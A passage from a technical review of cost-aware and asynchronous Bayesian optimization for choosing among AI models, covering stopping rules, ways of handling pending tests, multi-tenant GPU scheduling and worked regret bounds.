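Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, apply Weitzman's stopping condition to correlated candidates. After each test, the evaluator updates the posterior and stops if EI(x) ≤ λc(x) for every untested candidate. Equivalently, the evaluator stops when no index is above the incumbent, or when no candidate's EI per unit cost is above λ. The condition therefore works with either rule for choosing tests.

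For both rules, Xie and colleagues bound the expected sum of simple regret and priced cost. If the search begins with candidate x_1 and stops after τ tests, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x^*) - \max_{t\le\tau} f(x_t) + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}c(x_t)\Big] \;\le\; U + \lambda\,c(x_1), \qquad U = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*)\big] - \mu(x_1)$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss from stopping after the first test. So, on average, continuing to search with this rule is no worse than stopping there.

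The proof has two steps. As long as the search continues, at least one candidate has an EI above the price of its test, and both rules pick such a candidate. The EI per unit cost rule does so because the highest ratio of EI to cost is above λ. The index rule picks a candidate whose index g is above the incumbent, so the candidate's EI over the incumbent is higher than its EI over g, which equals the price of the test.

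The second step uses the fact that EI is the average amount by which a test raises the incumbent. Summing over all tests after the first shows that their expected total price is at most the expected total rise in the incumbent, which is also the expected reduction in regret.

The same reasoning applies to a search already under way. If λ = 0.01 and the scores of A, B and C are unrelated, the evaluator tests C and then, in 88% of cases, A. On average, this takes 1.13 hours, which carries a time penalty of 0.011, and raises the incumbent by 0.027.

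Because regret is never negative, the bound also implies that the expected total cost is at most c(x_1) + U/λ. An evaluator with a budget of B can therefore set λ = U/(B − c(x_1)) to stay within it on average. If the first test takes an hour and U is 0.10, a budget of 11 hours gives λ = 0.01. A single search can still exceed the budget, and the limit on the average only guarantees that the chance it takes more than 110 hours is at most 10%.

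The guarantee relies on exact tests and on the Bayesian assumption that the scores are drawn from the evaluator's statistical model. It is also rather weak, since it compares the search with stopping after one test, not with the best possible strategy. Xie and colleagues show that no general guarantee can be stronger, because stopping at once is the best strategy when every test costs more than the whole range of possible scores.

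They compared seven stopping rules on 35 tuning problems with 2,000 settings each and scored each rule by its regret plus priced cost. Their rule was among the best three on 21 to 26 problems, depending on λ, when they chose tests by the index, and on 24 to 28 when they used EI per unit cost. On two of three further problems, which involved image recognition, simpler rules did better, such as stopping after five tests without improvement.

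The rule tended to do worse when the search data and the final scoring data ranked the settings differently. On the problems where it missed the top three at a middle value of λ, the two sets of data shared an average of 36% of their best twenty settings, compared with 84% on the other problems. An evaluator who picks a model on one benchmark to use on another task faces the same difficulty.

Xie and colleagues also did not let any stopping rule end testing during the first 20 tests, because the model's estimates fluctuate a lot early on. With twelve candidates, this precaution would mean testing all of them.

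### When the evaluator has to estimate the cost

Snoek and colleagues did not know in advance how long each test would take. They fitted a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the test time, which keeps predicted times positive, and assumed that test times were unrelated to scores. Astudillo and colleagues model cost the same way in their experiments. Their multi-step rule can also assign some value to a test because it might show that similar candidates cost less to test than expected.

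When a test's cost is uncertain, the evaluator can calculate EI per unit cost in two ways. The first is to divide EI by the expected cost, which is exp(m + s²/2) if the logarithm of the cost has mean m and standard deviation s. The second, used by Snoek and colleagues, is to multiply EI by the expected value of 1/c(x), which is the same as dividing by exp(m − s²/2). For a test with a median cost of $16 and s = 1, the first method divides by $26 and the second by $9.70. Uncertainty about the cost therefore lowers a candidate's score under the first method and raises it under the second. The stopping guarantee holds only for the first method. Weitzman's result also holds for unknown costs if the expected cost replaces c(x).

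A simple model based on what drives the cost can help more than a flexible one. Gaussian processes predict poorly far from the data, so Lee and colleagues tried a linear formula based on the number of calculations a neural network needs. On four tuning problems, EI per unit cost with this formula saved an average of 27% of the budget compared with the Gaussian process. For a more complex type of network, the formula predicted costs better only with fewer than about 20 tests to learn from.

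*Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (Langerak, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on designers' estimates of cost. In its simulations, keeping a part of a prototype costs 1 unit, swapping in a part from an earlier version costs 10 and building a new one costs 100. The cost of a test therefore depends on what the designer has already built.

Langerak and colleagues ran plain EI and EI per unit cost 250 times each, with 25 tests per run. EI per unit cost ended with a higher regret, 1.14 compared with 1.01, but cost 2,101 units instead of 3,643. The difference in regret was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though results varied so much between runs that EI per unit cost may really be worse. When they gave both rules the same budget instead of the same number of tests, EI per unit cost did better at medium budgets. With 2,400 units, its regret was 0.80,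 compared with 2.70 for plain EI. With very small or very large budgets, there was little difference.

In a study where 12 people customised a joystick, the best designs from the two rules were about equally good, but using EI per unit cost reduced spending by 31%.

Langerak and colleagues also gave the rule wrong costs for one type of change at a time, from a tenth of the true cost to ten times as much. If all the estimates are wrong by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, so only errors in relative cost matter. When the estimate for swapping parts was too high, the rule selected building new parts more often, which used up the budget in fewer tests and raised the final regret.

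## How does the rule keep several devices busy at once?

An evaluator with M devices can run them synchronously, starting M tests together and waiting for all of them to finish before choosing the next M. It can also run them asynchronously, giving each device a new test as soon as that device is free.

Suppose there are eight devices, and test times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The slowest of eight tests takes 2.7 hours on average, so a synchronous evaluator, which waits for all eight to finish before starting more, completes eight tests in that time. An asynchronous one completes about 22, but has to choose each new test while seven results are still missing. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, proved that for Thompson sampling the extra tests eventually matter more than the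 missing results. Their proof assumes that a test's duration is unrelated to its score, which is doubtful for AI models, since larger ones tend to take longer to test and score higher.

### One pooled device or many separate ones

A service can also avoid the problem of missing results by using all its devices on one test at a time. *Ease.ml* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) did this at ETH Zurich, where more than ten research groups shared 24 GPUs. Before that, the groups booked machines in a shared calendar, but this system broke down within two weeks. They then submitted jobs to a queue, and one user used five GPUs for a week trying to improve a model that was already 99% accurate.

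Ease.ml decides which user to serve next and which model to train for that user. It picks the user by comparing how much better the best available model might be than the best one each user has so far. It then picks the model using an upper confidence bound that gives less weight to uncertainty when training is expensive.

A small example from Li and colleagues shows why the choice of user matters. Two users each have three models, which would score 90, 95 and 100 for the first user and 70, 95 and 100 for the second. A user without a trained model scores zero. If the service trains the first user's first two models, the users' gaps to their best possible scores total 215 over the two rounds. If it trains the first user's first model and then the second user's first model, the gaps total 150.

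On the image-classification tasks of 22 users, Ease.ml reached the same average accuracy up to 9.8 times as fast as the users' old habit of trying the most cited network first. It was also up to 4.1 times as fast as a system that chose models by EI per second and served users in turn. Li and colleagues attribute this second gain to how Ease.ml chooses which user to serve next, because serving users in turn did about as badly with upper confidence bounds as with EI.

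Whether to pool devices depends on how well one job can use many of them. Take eight tests that each need eight hours on one device. If eight devices make a test eight times as fast, pooling returns a result every hour, and each choice can use all the earlier results. Running one test per device would return all eight results at hour 8, so pooling is better. If eight devices make a test only four times as fast, pooling takes 16 hours instead of 8. Yu and colleagues developed their method for this second case, arguing that cloud services have far more devices than one training job can use efficiently. A benchmark of independent tasks is easier to split than a training job, so an evaluator who only tests finished models may be closer to the first case.

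### The algorithm step by step

Yu and colleagues call their method MM-GP-EI, for multi-device, multi-tenant EI with a Gaussian process. A tenant is a user. The method needs a prior mean and a kernel for all candidates, the cost of each test and each user's list of candidates. It then works as follows:

1. For each user, test the candidate with the highest prior mean.
2. When a device becomes free, update the posterior with all finished tests and set each user's incumbent to that user's best score so far.
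3. For every candidate that has not yet been started, calculate EI separately for each user who lists it, and add up the results.
4. Divide each sum by the cost of the test, and start the candidate with the highest ratio on the free device.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out, then give each user the best candidate tested for them.

If a_i is the incumbent of user i, the ratio in step 4 is

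$$\frac{1}{c(x)}\sum_{i\,:\,x \in \text{list of } i}\sigma_t(x)\,\tau\!\left(\frac{\mu_t(x)-a_i}{\sigma_t(x)}\right)$$

When several users list the same candidate, its score counts for all of them. This could happen if two teams rely on the same benchmark but are allowed to use different models. Suppose the first team is choosing among A, B and C, as before, with an incumbent of 0.80. The second team can use only B or an already tested model that scored 0.70.

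| Candidate | EI for team 1 | EI for team 2 | Sum | Hours | Sum per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0217 | not listed | 0.0217 | 1 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.0229 | 0.0867 | 0.1096 | 4 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.0083 | not listed | 0.0083 | 0.25 | 0.033 |

With two free devices, C goes to the first and B to the second. Without the second team, B would have come last. When C's test ends after 15 minutes, the evaluator updates the posterior and starts A on the free device.

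If every user has their own data, the same model trained for two users counts as two candidates. Each sum then has only one term, and the ratio determines which user to serve. Adding or comparing EI across users assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same to every user. Li and colleagues made the same assumption for ease.ml and expected it to fail as their users became more varied.

The method excludes pending candidates from the choice, so two devices never run the same test, but a pending test doesn't affect the posterior until its score arrives. Suppose a single user's list also contains C′, a slightly later checkpoint of C, with the same mean, standard deviation and test duration as C and a correlation of 0.95 with it. Both have an EI per hour of 0.033, the highest on the list. The method therefore runs C and C′ at the same time, although the score of one would remove most of the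 uncertainty about the other.

### Experiments with 22 image tasks and 17 Azure tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of records from the ease.ml project. One covers eight neural networks and 22 users with image-classification tasks. The other covers eight classifiers from Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning Studio and 17 users, each with a task from a Kaggle competition.

In each run, Yu and colleagues set aside eight random users to estimate the prior mean and covariances, leaving 14 users for the image tasks and nine for the Azure tasks. Eight users are few for this purpose, since eight models have 36 variances and covariances. Each run began by testing each user's two fastest models, instead of the model with the highest prior mean. They then compared their method with two alternatives that also used EI to choose each user's models but served users in random order or in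 turn.

With one device, the method was up to five times as fast as serving users in turn at reaching the same average gap to the best model on the Azure tasks, but it showed no marked gain on the image tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the spread in accuracy across each user's models, whose standard deviation averaged 0.12 on the Azure tasks but only 0.04 on the image tasks. After trying two image models, most users already had a reasonably good one, so it mattered less whom the service helped next. All three methods used EI within each user's list, so the experiment measures the benefit of choosing between users, not how well EI picks models for a single user.

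With four devices, the method was still clearly better than serving the nine Azure users in turn. With eight devices, the two approaches did almost equally well, because nearly every user had a device at any given time.

Yu and colleagues also simulated 50 users with 50 models each and measured how long the average gap took to fall to 0.01. They repeated this five times for each number of devices, and the time fell almost in proportion to the number of devices. The simulated scores came from a Gaussian process, as the method assumes, and were independent across users. With many more users than devices, pending tests mostly belong to different users, so they rarely duplicate one another. An evaluator with one list and eight devices would run all eight tests on related candidates and might not get the same speedup.

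### Ways of allowing for pending tests

Snoek and colleagues average EI over the scores that the pending tests might return:

$$\mathrm{EI}_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pending scores}}\big[\mathrm{EI}(x \mid \text{finished scores, pending scores})\big]$$

In practice, the software draws many possible sets of pending scores from the posterior, calculates EI for each set as if those scores were real, and averages the results. If C is pending, a high score for C would raise the estimate for C′ but also the incumbent, while a low score would make C′ unattractive. Averaging over these possibilities lowers the EI of C′ from 0.0083 to 0.0020.

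The Kriging believer, which takes less computation, fills in each pending score with its posterior mean. (Kriging is another name for prediction with a Gaussian process.) It treats C as if it had scored exactly 0.70. C′ then keeps its mean of 0.70, but its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.03, so its estimated chance of beating 0.80 is almost zero. This estimate is too low, because C has a 16% chance of scoring above 0.80, and C′ would then probably do so too.

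Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno (2026), in *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*, fill in the pending score with a random draw from the posterior instead of the mean. This takes about as little computing as the Kriging believer but retains the uncertainty about that score. The next choice then depends on the draw. The table shows this for a second device that becomes free while C is running, assuming that A is unrelated to C.

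| Treatment of the pending test of C | EI per hour of C′ | EI per hour of A | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.033 | 0.022 | C′ |
| Average over its possible scores | 0.008 | 0.019 | A |
| Fill in the mean, 0.70 | 0.00002 | 0.022 | A |
| Fill in a random draw of 0.65 | almost 0 | 0.022 | A |
| Fill in a random draw of 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.001 | C′ |

Penalisation methods multiply each candidate's ordinary value by a factor that is 0 at a pending candidate and rises to 1 with distance. How fast the factor rises depends on an estimate of how steeply scores can change between candidates. These methods suit settings such as a learning rate, where distance has a clear meaning. For a list of different AI models, the evaluator would first have to define a distance between them.

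Thompson sampling needs no adjustment because its choices are already random. Kandasamy and colleagues make a new random draw, based only on finished tests, whenever a device becomes free, so different devices usually get different candidates.

*AP-BMM* (2025) describes a method of searching for language model merges with a good trade-off between capability and cost. The method leaves pending tests out of the Gaussian process, but when it chooses a new merge to test, it counts only the improvement that merge would add to what the pending ones are likely to achieve.

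### Evidence for ignoring pending tests

*Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization* (Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) questions whether any of these adjustments is needed. Earlier work had assumed that plain rules would waste tests on candidates close to the pending ones. Riegler and colleagues point out that when devices run asynchronously, one becomes free only because a result has just arrived. That result changes the posterior, and therefore which candidate looks best.

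They compared plain EI, in its logarithmic form, and the plain upper confidence bound with seven or more alternatives on standard test functions, with 20 runs for each setting and random test times. They also used four more practical tasks:

- finding the starting conditions that led to a simulated planet, with up to 20 devices
- planning pest control at 25 stations
- tuning nine settings of a decision-tree method
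- tuning nine settings of an image classifier

The table shows how often each plain rule ended with lower regret than a given alternative on two test functions, Ackley (ten variables, eight devices) and Michalewicz (five variables, 16 devices).

| Alternative | Upper bound wins, Ackley | EI wins, Ackley | Upper bound wins, Michalewicz | EI wins, Michalewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 100% | 90% | 85% | 60% |
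| Upper bound with penalisation | 95% | 70% | 75% | 45% |
| Upper bound with Kriging believer | 75% | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| EI with Kriging believer | 95% | 55% | 85% | 50% |
| EI averaged over pending scores | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

The plain upper confidence bound beat each alternative in more than half the runs. Plain EI did about as well as the two versions of EI that allow for pending tests. The differences were far from statistically significant (p between 0.54 and 0.97), although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in 20 runs. Plain EI lost to the upper confidence bound with the Kriging believer on both functions. This probably has little to do with pending tests, since the plain upper confidence bound also beat plain EI, in 85% and 75% of runs on the two functions.

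On the two tuning tasks, plain EI did very well, and the plain rules gained more from extra devices than the alternatives did. Riegler and colleagues also measured the distance from each new test to the nearest pending one. The plain rules did not systematically repeat pending tests, and their distances were similar to when they ran one test at a time. The alternatives kept larger distances and seem to have explored too much as a result.

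These findings apply less well to an evaluator with a list of models. Each run began with tests spread evenly over the search space, so the plain rules never had to fill all the devices at once without new results. Riegler and colleagues also re-estimated the kernel after every result, whereas Yu and colleagues keep a kernel estimated from past users. Riegler and colleagues found that re-estimating did much to move the search to new areas early on.

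If the kernel is fixed and the new result is unrelated to the pending test, near-duplicates can still be tested at the same time. Suppose C has just started when A's test ends with a score of 0.82. The incumbent rises to 0.82, which lowers the EI per hour to 0.022 for C′ and 0.004 for B. C′ therefore still goes next, before C's score is known. The loss here is only 15 minutes, but it would be greater for checkpoints that take a day to test. The experiments also did not divide EI by cost, which matters here since C′ comes first only because its test is short.

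Riegler and colleagues proved a regret bound for the plain upper confidence bound but not for EI, so the support for plain EI comes entirely from their experiments. Even the upper confidence bound they tested differs slightly from the one in the proof, because they fixed the multiple of the standard deviation at √2, while the proof requires it to grow slowly with the number of tests.

### What missing results cost in the proofs

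Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extended the upper confidence bound rule to batches of tests. Their analysis measures the cost of missing results by how much the pending tests could reveal. Kandasamy and colleagues used this idea for Thompson sampling and showed that after n tests on M devices, ignoring constant factors,

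$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\xi_M\,\gamma_n \log n}{n}}$$

Here γ_n is the maximum information gain, and ½ log ξ_M is an upper limit on the information that M − 1 pending tests can add to what the finished tests provide. With one device, ξ_M is 1. Riegler and colleagues' bound for the plain upper confidence bound has the same form.

The multiplier can be large. In the o4-mini example, with a prior variance of 100 and a noise variance of 64, one test yields 0.47 units of information. One pending test makes ξ_M equal to 2.56 and raises the bound by a factor of 1.6. Seven pending tests of unrelated candidates make ξ_M about 726 and raise the bound by a factor of 27. With exact tests, ξ_M is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

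Desautels and colleagues found a way to keep the multiplier constant, which also works for Thompson sampling. The evaluator first tests the candidates with the largest uncertainty, regardless of their estimated scores. The number of these initial tests must grow somewhat faster than the number of devices. Takeno and Iwazaki call this phase ineffective in practice, and an evaluator who can run only a dozen tests might use them all on it.

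In August 2026, Takeno and Iwazaki proved a bound for Thompson sampling that needs no such phase. They write Q for the number of results still missing at each choice, so Q + 1 devices are running. They assume noisy tests and a fixed function of bounded norm. Earlier methods of proof gave the first of these bounds on expected cumulative regret, and theirs gives the second:

$$\sqrt{Q\,\gamma_{T/Q}\,\gamma_T\,T\log T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_Q + \gamma_T\sqrt{T\log T}$$

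T_Q depends on Q and the kernel but not on the number of tests T. The other term in the second bound is the known bound for running one test at a time. The delay therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret in the second bound, and that amount per test shrinks as T grows. In the first bound, the delay multiplies the regret by a factor that remains however long the search runs.

The proof divides the tests into two groups by the posterior variance of the candidate's score, given the results that were finished when the test began. If this variance was at least η²/Q, the missing results may have led to a poor choice. At most 6Qγ_T + Q tests fall in this group, and each adds at most a constant to the regret. The variances for the remaining tests add up to at most 8η²γ_T, which does not depend on Q. A further step replaces the bound 6Qγ_T + Q with T_Q.

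Some added regret proportional to Q is unavoidable, because the evaluator has to choose the first tests before seeing any results. Takeno and Iwazaki do not know whether T_Q is the smallest possible addition. With exact tests, their bound for a very smooth kernel is of order Q√(log T), so the delay again multiplies the bound, but the bound hardly grows with the number of tests. In simulations with up to 32 missing results, the delay had only a mild effect, especially when at most four were missing.

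Sugiura and colleagues make the Bayesian assumption instead. For their randomised Kriging believer with M devices and noisy tests, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le B_T + \sqrt{C\,M\,T\,\gamma_{T/M}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_T] \le \frac{B_T}{T}$$

where B_T is a bound for running one test at a time, of order √(Tγ_T) apart from logarithmic factors. C is constant for a finite list. The number of devices still increases the bound on cumulative regret, but it does not appear in the bound on simple regret. An evaluator who only needs a good final recommendation therefore has the same guarantee after T tests with eight devices as with one.

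A random draw from the posterior has the same distribution as the missing scores, so the rule behaves as if it were testing an imagined set of scores one at a time. Its average regret on those imagined scores is at most B_T/T. The expected simple regret cannot rise as results come in, so after all T results it is no higher than this average. The argument would fail if the rule filled in the posterior mean instead, because real scores vary around their mean.

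In experiments with batches of 4, 8 and 16 tests, the randomised version did about as well as the ordinary Kriging believer and penalisation in nearly all cases. Sugiura and colleagues did not compare it with plain rules. In a synchronous batch, no result arrives between one choice and the next, so Riegler and colleagues' argument for plain rules would not apply.

The bounds of Sugiura and colleagues hold for the upper confidence bound and for a variant of EI that replaces the incumbent with the highest score in a random draw from the posterior. They do not cover ordinary EI, although the experiments included it. Yu and colleagues proved a bound on time-integrated regret for ordinary EI on several devices. Like their algorithm, the bound ignores pending tests, but it requires every test to be exact.

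## How much regret can build up when every test is exact?

For N users and M devices, the bound that Yu and colleagues proved on time-integrated regret up to hour H is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^H \big[f(x_i^*)-f(x_i^*(s))\big]\,ds \;\lesssim\; (\mathrm{MIU}+M)\,\frac{N^2}{M}\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(x_i^*)$$

Here c̄ is the average time to test the users' best candidates. MIU, the maximum incremental uncertainty, is a sum of posterior standard deviations. It grows with the number of tests, but more slowly when candidates are similar. The sign ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

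The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that no candidate's prior standard deviation exceeds 1, which only fixes the unit of the scores. In the o4-mini example, where the prior standard deviation was 10 percentage points, one unit would be 10 points. The second, much stronger assumption is that at every moment, every candidate's true score lies within R posterior standard deviations of its posterior mean, for some fixed R. The hidden constant depends on R.

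### One user and one device

With N = M = 1, the bound is (MIU + 1)·c(x*), apart from the constant. It doesn't include the test costs of the other candidates, even though the evaluator may spend most of the time testing them.

This is because the rule divides EI by test time. When the best candidate takes one hour to test, the rule runs a ten-hour test first only if that test has at least ten times the EI. Long tests therefore go first only when a large improvement seems possible, and the uncertainty in the list limits how often that can happen.

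The bound still includes the best candidate's test time because dividing EI by test time can also delay the right test. If the best candidate takes 100 hours to test, its EI per hour is low, so the rule tests many quicker candidates first, and regret builds up while they run.

This reasoning covers only tests chosen by EI per hour. The algorithm picks each user's first candidate by its prior mean, however long the test takes, so time has to be counted only after those first tests.

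### What MIU adds up

Let K_S be the prior covariance matrix of a set S of s candidates, and let S′ be the same set without one of them. Yu and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{MIU}_s=\max_{S'\subset S,\ |S|=s,\ |S'|=s-1}\sqrt{\frac{\det K_S}{\det K_{S'}}}, \qquad \mathrm{MIU}=\sum_{s=2}^{T}\mathrm{MIU}_s$$

where T is the number of tests started by hour H. If det K_S′ is zero, they set the ratio to zero.

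The ratio of determinants is the posterior variance of the extra candidate once the scores of the others are known. For the two o4-mini settings, the determinant of the full matrix is 100² − 80² = 3,600. Dividing by 100 gives a variance of 36, and its square root is the standard deviation of 6 points calculated earlier. MIU_s is the largest standard deviation that any candidate can still have after s − 1 exact tests of other candidates.

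Information gain measures something similar but fails when tests are exact. Srinivas and colleagues show that the information from T tests equals

$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\eta^2}\Big)$$

For a candidate with a standard deviation of 1, one test yields 2.3 units of information if the noise η is 0.1, and 4.6 units if η is 0.01. Each tenfold drop in noise adds another 2.3 units, so the information is infinite at η = 0. MIU avoids this by adding up the standard deviations without comparing them with the noise.

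The table shows MIU when all candidates have a prior standard deviation of 1 and the evaluator tests the whole list.

| How the scores are related | MIU, 10 candidates | MIU, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 99 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between every pair | 3.2 | 32 |
| Three hidden factors determine every score | at most 2 | at most 2 |

A correlation of 0.9 between scores lowers MIU by about two-thirds, but MIU still grows linearly. Such scores behave like the sum of a shared part with variance 0.9 and an individual part with variance 0.1. A few tests reveal most of the shared part but nothing about the individual part of the next candidate, so each new candidate adds at least √0.1, or about 0.32, to MIU.

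In the third case, every score is a weighted sum of the same three unknown quantities, so three suitable tests are enough to determine all the scores.

If MIU grows more slowly than the time elapsed, the bound on average regret per hour goes to zero. Yu and colleagues note that the bound doesn't go to zero when candidates are independent, which they find plausible because earlier results then don't help choose the next test. It also doesn't go to zero at a correlation of 0.9. But regret doesn't necessarily grow linearly when its bound does. On a finite list, regret stops growing once the best candidate has returned its score.

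### How the proof works

The proof first compares EI with the improvement that a test would really bring. Let a be the incumbent and write κ for τ(R)/τ(−R), where τ is the function in the EI formula. Then

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\max(f(x)-a,\,0)\;\le\;\mathrm{EI}(x)\;\le\;\max(f(x)-a,\,0)+(R+1)\,\sigma_t(x)$$

The upper limit holds because the posterior mean can exceed the true score by at most Rσ, and στ(z) is at most σ(z + 1) when z is positive. The first lower limit holds because EI is never less than μ − a, which is at least the true improvement minus Rσ. The second applies when the candidate beats the incumbent. Its mean is then at most Rσ below a, so its EI is at least στ(−R). The first lower limit is higher for large improvements and the second for small ones. They are equal when the true improvement is στ(R), where both are 1/κ times that improvement.

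These limits are far apart. Candidate C from the earlier example had a mean of 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.10 and an EI of 0.0083 against an incumbent of 0.80. If R = 2 and C's true score is 0.90, the highest that R allows, the limits on its EI are 0.0004 and 0.40.

The second step uses the choice that the rule made. Suppose a device is testing x while the best candidate x* is still waiting. When the test of x began, x* was also available, so x had at least as much EI per hour. Combining this with the lower limit gives

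$$f(x^*)-a\;\le\;\kappa\,\mathrm{EI}(x^*)\;\le\;\kappa\,c(x^*)\,\frac{\mathrm{EI}(x)}{c(x)}$$

The test of x lasts c(x) hours, and the gap cannot widen during that time. The test therefore adds at most κ·c(x*)·EI(x) to the regret, because c(x) cancels.

Adding this up over all tests requires a limit on the sum of their EIs. By the upper limit in the first step, that sum is at most the sum of the true improvements plus (R + 1) times the sum of the standard deviations. With one device, each true improvement raises the incumbent, so together they cannot exceed the range of the scores. Yu and colleagues call this limit C. The gap can also be as large as C during the c(x*) hours in which x* itself is being tested. For one user and one device, the result is

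$$\text{time-integrated regret}\;\le\;c(x^*)\Big[\kappa(R+1)\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sigma_{(s)}+\kappa C+C\Big]$$

where σ_(s) is the standard deviation of the candidate in test s when that test began.

The last step replaces the sum of standard deviations with MIU. When test s begins on a single device, s − 1 results are known, so σ_(s) is at most MIU_s. With M devices, up to M − 1 of those results are still missing, so at least s − M are known and σ_(s) is at most MIU_{s−M+1}. The first M tests may start with no results, and each contributes at most 1, so the sum is at most MIU + M.

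Other proofs for exact tests also depend on how fast posterior standard deviations shrink. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) derives a tight limit on these deviations for the upper confidence bound rule, and suggests that this limit could extend many existing proofs from noisy tests to exact ones.

### More devices and more users

With several devices, the inequality in the second step holds for each device separately. If M devices are running tests while x* waits, each gives an upper limit on the same gap. The gap cannot exceed the average of these M limits, which puts 1/M in front of the sum over all tests.

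The main part of the bound is then proportional to (MIU + M)/M, or MIU/M + 1. For ten independent candidates, this is 10 with one device, 4 with three devices and 2 with nine. It never falls below 1, so extra devices help little once M exceeds MIU. For ten candidates with a correlation of 0.9, it is 4.2 with one device and 2.1 with three. Similar candidates lower the bound, but the speedup from extra devices also levels off sooner, because the first M tests begin before any of their results can inform the others.

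The terms with C don't shrink at all when M grows. The theorem hides them in its constant.

One factor of N comes from adding up regret over users. The other arises because a test can improve the best score of every user who lists the candidate. If each user has a separate list, a test helps only one user, and one factor of N is enough in the proof's uncertainty term. But MIU then tends to grow with N instead, because it covers the candidates of all users together. One would also expect a quadratic increase from a queue. If twice as many users share the same devices, each waits about twice as long, so the total wait across users is about four times as long.

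### The size of the hidden constant

Yu and colleagues do not work out how large κ is, so the figures below are new calculations from their formulas. The last column replaces their lower limit on EI with the best one the same assumption allows.

| R | κ in the proof | Smallest κ that would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 237 | 17 |
| 3 | 7,850 | 283 |

Take ten candidates with a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Each takes one hour to test, and R is 2, so scores lie between −2 and 2. The sum of standard deviations is at most 3.2 + 1 = 4.2. With C = 2, the explicit bound is 237 × 3 × 4.2 + 237 × 2 + 2, or about 3,500 unit-hours. (Two scores could differ by as much as 4. Using C = 4 would raise the bound to about 3,950.)

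Testing all ten candidates takes ten hours in any order. The gap is never more than 4, so the regret is at most 40. The theorem's bound is almost 90 times as high, and even with the smallest possible κ it would be about 255. With ten devices, the explicit bound drops only to about 1,400, although every test would be finished after an hour.

When test times differ, the theorem's bound has the advantage of depending only on the test time of the best candidate, x*. An evaluator can get the same benefit without a statistical model by running the shortest tests first. Every test up to and including that of x* then takes at most c(x*) hours, so with n candidates and a gap of at most 4, the regret is at most 4n·c(x*). Each extra candidate adds 4c(x*) to this bound, whereas at a correlation of 0.9 it adds at least 224c(x*) to the theorem's bound. The theorem can therefore give a smaller bound than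 shortest-first testing only if MIU grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

### Can R stay fixed?

If the scores are draws from a Gaussian process, no fixed R is certain to hold, and a longer list of candidates needs a larger R. Srinivas and colleagues show that, at a given moment, the chance that some score lies more than R standard deviations from its mean is at most n·exp(−R²/2) for n candidates. Keeping this bound constant as n increases requires R to grow roughly as √(2 log n).

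For ten independent candidates, the chance that all scores are within two standard deviations is only 63%. The next table shows the R needed for a chance of 95%.

| Independent candidates | R needed | κ in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | about 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | about 700,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | over a billion |

κ contains a factor of about exp(R²/2), so it grows faster than the list itself. For independent normal scores, the theorem therefore never gives a better guarantee than testing everything, cheapest first. This goes further than the objection that MIU grows linearly, because the constant gets worse at the same time.

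A fixed R makes more sense under the frequentist assumption. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, had already derived a bound containing the factor τ(R)/τ(−R) for EI with exact tests on a single device. Bull proves that if the norm of the scores is at most B, the prediction error is at most B posterior standard deviations, so B can serve as R for every candidate at all times.

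The constant still depends heavily on how well the scores fit the kernel. In the o4-mini example, κ is about 9 if both settings beat expectations equally (a norm of 0.85) and about 1,500 if one beats them and the other falls equally short (a norm of 2.56). An evaluator would need to know the limit B before testing to tell which guarantee applies.

Bull also found that a common way of setting the prior variance makes the constant grow very quickly with the number of tests. Software often estimates this variance from the scores themselves by maximum likelihood, which divides a sum of squares by the number of tests. For a function of bounded norm, the estimated standard deviation after t tests is then at most B/√t, so the ratio that replaces R is at least √t. That makes κ at least 237 after four tests, 7,850 after nine and about 560,000 after sixteen. Bull also proved that on some smooth functions,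 EI with this estimate will almost certainly never get close to the optimum, however many tests it runs. Leaving out the division by t restores convergence, although the resulting standard deviation looks far too large to anyone who believes the model.

The theorem is useful when a few hidden factors explain all the scores. Suppose there are three independent standard normal factors. The distance between any score and its posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations, is then at most the length of the vector of three factors. That length is below 2.8 with 95% probability, however long the list is, so a fixed R is reasonable. MIU is at most 2. With R = 2, a limit that holds with 74% probability, the explicit bound is about 2,600 times c(x*) for a list of any length. The bound for cheapest-first testing exceeds this at about 650 candidates.

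The theorem shows how regret scales with devices, users and costs when the list of models is long, its structure is simple and R stays fixed, but the number it produces for a list of a dozen models is useless.

### Long lists and few tests

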